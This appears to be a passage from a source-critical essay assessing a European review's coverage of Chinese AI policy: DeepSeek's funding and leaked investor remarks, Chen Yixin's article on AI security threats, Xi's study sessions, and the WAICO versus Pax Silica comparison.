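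His word isn't enough on the number of chips either. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek publicly admitted to having 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, while the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 from the newer Hopper generation. On originality, EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, judged that DeepSeek couldn't have achieved its results without American research and hardware. The institute also pointed out that R1 wasn't fully open source, because DeepSeek hadn't released the complete training data and code.

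### What Liang told investors in 2026

Liang spoke to potential investors for almost four hours at a closed online meeting on 20 May 2026, and a transcript spread across Chinese social media in late July. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), one of the published versions, carries a warning that software transcribed the recording and AI tidied the text without separating the speakers. Names and numbers may be wrong, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript. Yao searched for the original audio but couldn't find it.

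Even so, the substance is probably genuine. Li and Wen's (2026) digest for the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the meeting and the content. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that the company did not officially confirm the document. But according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests that the document was not a forgery.

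Individual words are less reliable. In Tencent Technology's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, Liang appears to describe *not* releasing models openly as giving up gains to others. In a selection by the Chinese outlet elsewhere, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), he instead describes open release as giving up gains, which is the only version that fits the rest of what he said.

The numbers in translations also need checking. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June, raising about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). An English version from the Chinese outlet 36Kr is off by a factor of ten, an easy mistake because Chinese counts large sums in units of a hundred million. A bilingual text edited by Sinocism (2026) gives the right amount in both languages, over 50 billion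 yuan or about $7.4 billion. Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan and the internet company Tencent 10 billion. The national AI investment fund contributed 1 billion, about 2% of the total, so even in 2026 "Pekín" was a small shareholder.

The funding round broke with Liang's old position that money wasn't the problem. He told investors that keeping the team together was the one interest he wouldn't give up, and according to Huxiu's summary, the new money had greatly reduced the risk of losing people. This fits his earlier claim that the team is the company's real advantage, but it also suggests that curiosity alone wasn't enough to keep them.

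His account of the gap with the United States had changed more. In 2024 he had stressed originality and confidence. According to Wen Wei Po's *7300字乾貨版！DeepSeek創始人梁文鋒閉門會實錄曝光* (2026), a repost of Li and Wen's digest, he now attributed every visible difference, including talent, to computing resources. He said DeepSeek couldn't train a model the size of the largest ones even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. Training would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and research would need more. The change may reflect two more years of export controls, but Liang was also speaking to people who could fund chip purchases.

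Phoenix Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives Liang Wenfeng's estimate that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind with a twentieth of the computing power. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips, a group that includes the H100 and H800. Huxiu's page assigns this number to DeepSeek in one place and to the whole of China in another, and they can't both be right. The number is well below Patel's guess of 50,000, but counting in "equivalents" gives weaker chips less weight, so the two figures may be closer than they look.

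These remarks support Pajot's view of export controls better than the review's. Liang said that efficient models matter more when chips are scarce, because they let a company train a larger model on the same hardware. He also said that the shortage stopped DeepSeek from scaling up. He called OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the most efficient companies in the field and thought they had probably burned the least money, so he did not share the picture of thrifty Chinese engineers and wasteful Americans.

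He was also franker about the economics of open release. DeepSeek sets its prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. Outside companies that run its models have higher costs, so they can't undercut it. He said open release would hurt DeepSeek if it wanted a hundredfold profit, because those companies could then charge less. In 2024 he had described the profit on V2 as small, so either the margin had since grown or he considered a profit of this size small. His commitment to openness therefore has a commercial basis as well as a cultural one, and it doesn't depend on Xi's support for open source.

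Another of Liang's remarks is relevant to the question of H100 chips. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek could get around the controls in 2026. That makes Pajot's second possibility more plausible, but it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024.

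Liang's priorities also differ from those of the official texts. ChinaTalk found that the dangers of very advanced AI never came up in four hours. Two months later, Xi made the risk of losing control a theme of his Shanghai speech. Liang did, however, speak of a "historic mission" to overcome China's dependence on foreign hardware, which is close to the Party's language.

By November DeepSeek had raised another 105.5 billion yuan, led by Tencent and companies linked to the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. It had also increased its prices overall in August, when it introduced separate peak and off-peak rates for its V4-Pro model. It reportedly planned to pre-train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips, which it had previously used only to run models. The review's January 2025 forecast looks half right. Using AI does take more computing power, and DeepSeek now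 charges more for it, but the fixed cost of staying near the frontier has also risen.

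## The review's analyses of Chinese AI strategy

Le Grand Continent makes its fullest argument about China's aims in AI in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (21 September 2026), an annotated translation of the article by Chen Yixin, the minister of State Security. Halter signs it, though the metadata credit Puel. The review's argument is in the headline, summary, introduction and notes, and the rest is Chen's text. Quotations from the page need to distinguish between the two, because Chen and his French commentator stress different things.

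### Halter's argument and Chen's text

The review argues under the headline that, for Beijing, the AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. In the introduction, Halter contrasts the alarm of Western executives and politicians with Chinese reticence, and writes that the Party worries above all about its grip on politics. His evidence is Chen's article, which had drawn wide comment in China and abroad. He observes that Chen follows every convention of official language, including a reference to Xi's "important thought" on making China a cyber power. He also writes that Chen, a security minister, could have only called for global governance, which implies that what Chen chose to add is the revealing part.

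Chen's opening is calmer than the French headline and presents industrial policy before any danger. His own title, as the Chinese business magazine Caixin printed it, means roughly "Build a strong security barrier for AI on all fronts and promote the healthy and orderly development of AI". The second half repeats the end of the headline from the April 2025 study session word for word. Chen's first quotation from Xi also comes from that session, judging by the link in Cowhig's translation. Chen then lists eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI governance, starting with AI as a strategic industry that belongs in the overall plan for national development. Chen then turns to the familiar formulas on self-reliance and practical applications, with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline.

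Chen then lists six dangers, starting with the threat to political security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He explained that hostile forces could use it to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk. The other five dangers are cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms in "social governance", and war.

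The passage on political security fits Halter's thesis exactly, but much of the rest could have come from any country's security minister. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that finding software flaws and writing malware had become much faster. He didn't allege that anyone had used either against China. Martin points out that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had issued a similar warning in June. Chen's concerns about data are just as common. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his warning that foreign agencies were using AI to collect state data, trade secrets and private information, and that careless Chinese users were putting sensitive material into foreign AI products.

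Chen wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on specific laws. He doesn't propose slowing down, and the research he wants on the chips and software underlying AI would speed China up. In the same article, he attacks export controls and "closed-source ecosystems" and calls AI an "international public good". Halter is right that Chen puts the Party's hold on politics at the top of his list of dangers. But "above all" is a strong phrase for one of six dangers in an article where Chen also calls for more chip research.

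The genre matters here too, because it is Chen's job to list threats and he publishes such lists regularly. In April 2026 he wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, about six categories of threat to the country as a whole. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists foreign-backed subversion first and the technology contest between great powers last. He had also written for the internet regulator's magazine in September 2025, almost exactly a year before the article that Halter presents. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that he described other countries' attempts to hold back China's industry and block its partnerships as the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity. Liu's *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* covers another of Chen's warnings in the same journal,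 which already mentioned "AI-driven cognitive warfare" and called online rumour the most prevalent hazard.

The September 2026 article belongs to a series, though a reader of the review alone could easily take it for a sudden alarm. The fear of machine-made rumours wasn't new. The American models were a newer element, as was the revised framework for AI governance that the regulator released the next day, at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. The framework covers autonomous agents and robots and identifies "loss of control" as a core risk. Martin notes that it is guidance, not law. Still, it shows that at least one Chinese authority was thinking about dangers that have little to do with rumours or Party rule.

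Halter's claim that Chinese leaders had stayed discreet also needs qualifying. A week before his page appeared, *Cina contro Usa sull'AI* (Ray, 2026) reported that Beijing was rejecting the calls for a slowdown and accusing Washington of alarmism. Beijing was therefore fairly vocal on the subject.

As for the headline, Xi had expressed some unease. On 8 July 2026 he told an audience of scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong", but adds that the speech was generally upbeat. Eleven days later, in a commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech, Xinhua's reporters insisted that keeping AI controllable did not mean putting it in shackles. They borrowed Xi's image of a horse that should run both fast and steadily. A writer in the People's Daily made a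 similar point on 1 December, calling safety and control an increasingly important precondition for high-quality development. "Fear" is too strong a word for this, because Xi seems to think that China can go faster if the Party keeps control of AI, though that may be optimistic.

### The November 2025 study session

The Politburo held a session on the Party's control of opinion on 28 November 2025. Such a session is a good place to look for evidence of whether the Party fears AI mainly as a threat to that control. Shi Jianzhong, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, lectured on "online ecosystem governance", the Party's term for managing what people publish and see on the internet. Xi then asked for a permanent system to keep the atmosphere online "clean and correct".

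The readout's opening paragraphs do not mention AI. Xi wanted platforms, the agencies that manage online personalities, and "self-media" (individuals who run public accounts on services such as WeChat) to spread "positive energy". He also said that the Party had effectively contained the chaos online and that the situation was improving. In the introduction to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, the translators conclude that the Party still worries about its control of online debate, but that Xi seems to see AI more as a way to strengthen that control than as a threat to it.

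This is close to the opposite of the review's headline, and it concerns Xi himself. State programmes are also evidence against the headline. According to Cowhig's summary, the government section of the "AI Plus" programme covers public safety, law enforcement and the governance of cyberspace. A state that saw AI mainly as a danger to its authority would be unlikely to plan to use it for policing and censorship.

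But the session doesn't refute Chen, because it took place ten months before his article and models improved a great deal in between. Xi also wanted to present the system he leads as successful, whereas Chen leads a ministry that gains from alarm. The two views could both be right, since AI can help a censor find forbidden posts and help the censor's opponents write thousands of new ones. Whether the Party benefits overall depends on which of these improves faster. Neither Martin nor China Daily relays any example from Chen of an AI rumour campaign that did real damage, so there is little evidence to judge by.

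European Values, a think tank in Prague, goes further than Halter in a comment on Xi's plans for online platforms, asserting that "AI safety" in China means the regime's security, not the protection of users. That is too absolute, since Chen mentioned citizens' privacy and Xinhua's commentary on the Shanghai speech covers biased algorithms and misuse of personal data. Chinese officials put the regime's security first and often treat other risks as part of it, but they do discuss those risks.

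### WAICO and Pax Silica

The review's other main piece on strategy is Marin Saillofest's WAICO briefing of 22 July 2026. He concludes that WAICO mostly cannot rival Pax Silica, the American-led group for supply chains in AI and advanced technology.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, founded WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July. Only two, Belarus and Serbia, are European. Oman is the only one in the Middle East, and none are in North America. Most are in South-East Asia, Central Asia and Africa. Saillofest concludes that, for now, WAICO is less a world organisation than a platform for the Global South, especially for countries that take part in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

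He then compares what the members of each group bring. In his account, Pax Silica includes:

- the Netherlands, which has a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips;
- South Korea, which makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need;
- the United Kingdom, for its role in the ARM chip architecture;
- Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have capital and cheap energy for data centres.

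Taiwan, which makes over 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, attended the group's June summit in Washington but did not sign up. Saillofest writes that no member of WAICO holds a strategic position in AI.

Taken literally, that last claim is wrong, because he counts China among the 29, and China has some of the world's best open-weight models and its own chip industry, though a constrained one. He presumably means that none of the other 28 controls a bottleneck in the supply chain. That is a fair point, and it undermines the description of WAICO as a technological bloc, because China's partners could supply very little to replace Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory.

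Saillofest names Iran and Egypt as BRICS countries that could still join WAICO, and calls India and the Emirates the group's two remaining members. This seems to mean that every other BRICS country, including Russia, had signed. If so, his regional count of two European members doesn't treat Russia as part of Europe. That is defensible, but the briefing doesn't explain it, and it makes WAICO look slightly more marginal than it is.

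WAICO's member count shows how many governments were willing to sign and roughly where China's diplomatic reach is greatest, but not how much they will spend, whose chips they will buy or how they will vote on technical standards. According to Saillofest, Beijing hopes to reach 40 or even 50 members. That would make WAICO more representative, but not necessarily more powerful. Countries that join one group also aren't necessarily loyal to it alone. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, and India is in Pax Silica while remaining in the BRICS.

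The comparison also judges WAICO by Pax Silica's purpose, which is to secure supply chains. It makes sense to ask which bottlenecks Pax Silica's members control, but Beijing presents WAICO as a forum for training, joint projects and discussion of AI rules. A country with no chip plants, spare capital or cheap energy has little to offer Pax Silica, but it may still need engineers and a say in the rules. DigiChina's forum on the 2026 conference covers two issues that affect such a country: whether AI agents from different countries will be able to work together, and how governments should protect personal data when agents need so much of it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing, which gave WAICO some legitimacy beyond the countries friendly to China.

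There is also a more strategic case for it. *Q&A with Hao Chen*, a Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia interview at Harvard about a forthcoming paper, introduces the argument that the usual talk of an "AI race" hides what the two countries are competing for. The outcome may depend on how widely each country's AI spreads rather than on who has the most capable model. The scholar Di wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure in the early stages to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. If the contest is over adoption, 28 partners without a strategic position in AI could be worth more than Saillofest's comparison suggests, because they are potential users.

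Supporters of WAICO tend to be close to it. Chen Zhimin (2026) set out China's vision of AI governance in *AI for good, co-creating the future*, a piece for the state broadcaster CGTN. He is a vice president of Fudan University in Shanghai and directs a governance centre that was launched at the 2025 World AI Conference. More neutral evidence would be a budget, a list of projects or a rule that members had changed against China's wishes. Xi's Shanghai speech offered few training places for so many countries. China's security minister warns citizens against putting sensitive data into foreign AI services, and members might apply the same warning to Chinese ones. However, a government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids much of the problem.

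### The five-year plan and Dan Wang

Two other pieces bear on AI only indirectly. For the October 2025 plenum and the new five-year plan, the review used the Asia Society specialists' forecast, which covers the whole economy. The plan itself is better evidence of what the Party decided. Europeans read it mainly for its economic targets, but it had also given Chen, the security minister, a mandate, and by September 2026 it had become part of the argument about AI security. Caixin's summary of Chen's article highlights his call to carry out the plan's reforms of the national security system and to improve AI governance faster.

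In the same month as Chen's article, the review's Sunday edition ran *Xi Jinping est en train de bâtir un empire provincial* (2026), "Xi Jinping is building a provincial empire", a piece featuring Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and industry. According to the summary, Wang explained at the Café de Flore in Paris why he had become pessimistic about China, optimistic about Trump's America and "apocalyptic" about Europe. Wang was discussing the country as a whole, and his pessimism doesn't imply that its AI companies are weak. But the headline presents a very different Xi from the one described in July as having a plan to ruin Silicon Valley.

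### Confident challenger or anxious Party

These pieces have different authors and subjects, and they don't agree. In July the review presented Xi as an attacker and, five days later, WAICO as a club without strategic weight. In September its headlines described Xi as frightened of AI and as the head of a provincial empire. Someone who read only the headlines might mistake these differences for a collapse in Chinese policy over the summer.

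One way to reconcile them is to separate home from abroad. In *La Cina teme l'AI, ma vuole venderla a tutti. Report Bruegel*, an Italian article on research by the think tank Bruegel, Zapponini (2026) does this by saying that China fears AI but wants to sell it to everyone. The fear he describes is that machines will replace people, whereas the fear Halter describes is for the Party. Zapponini's distinction is useful, but the evidence doesn't fit it neatly. The distinction implies that Xi should be afraid of AI at home and confident abroad, but CSET found him fairly confident about it at home, and Saillofest found an organisation short of strong partners abroad.

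Chen's article is a better guide to Chinese AI strategy than any of the headlines because it covers both openness and security. He wants China to lead in AI and share it with the developing world, and he wants the state to watch it closely. These aims are easy to combine in most of the measures he proposes. They are hardest to combine for open-weight models, which China can't recall once foreigners have downloaded them. The export controls that Beijing was preparing by October would put security ahead of openness, and WAICO members that had built public services on Chinese models would be among those left waiting for the next version.
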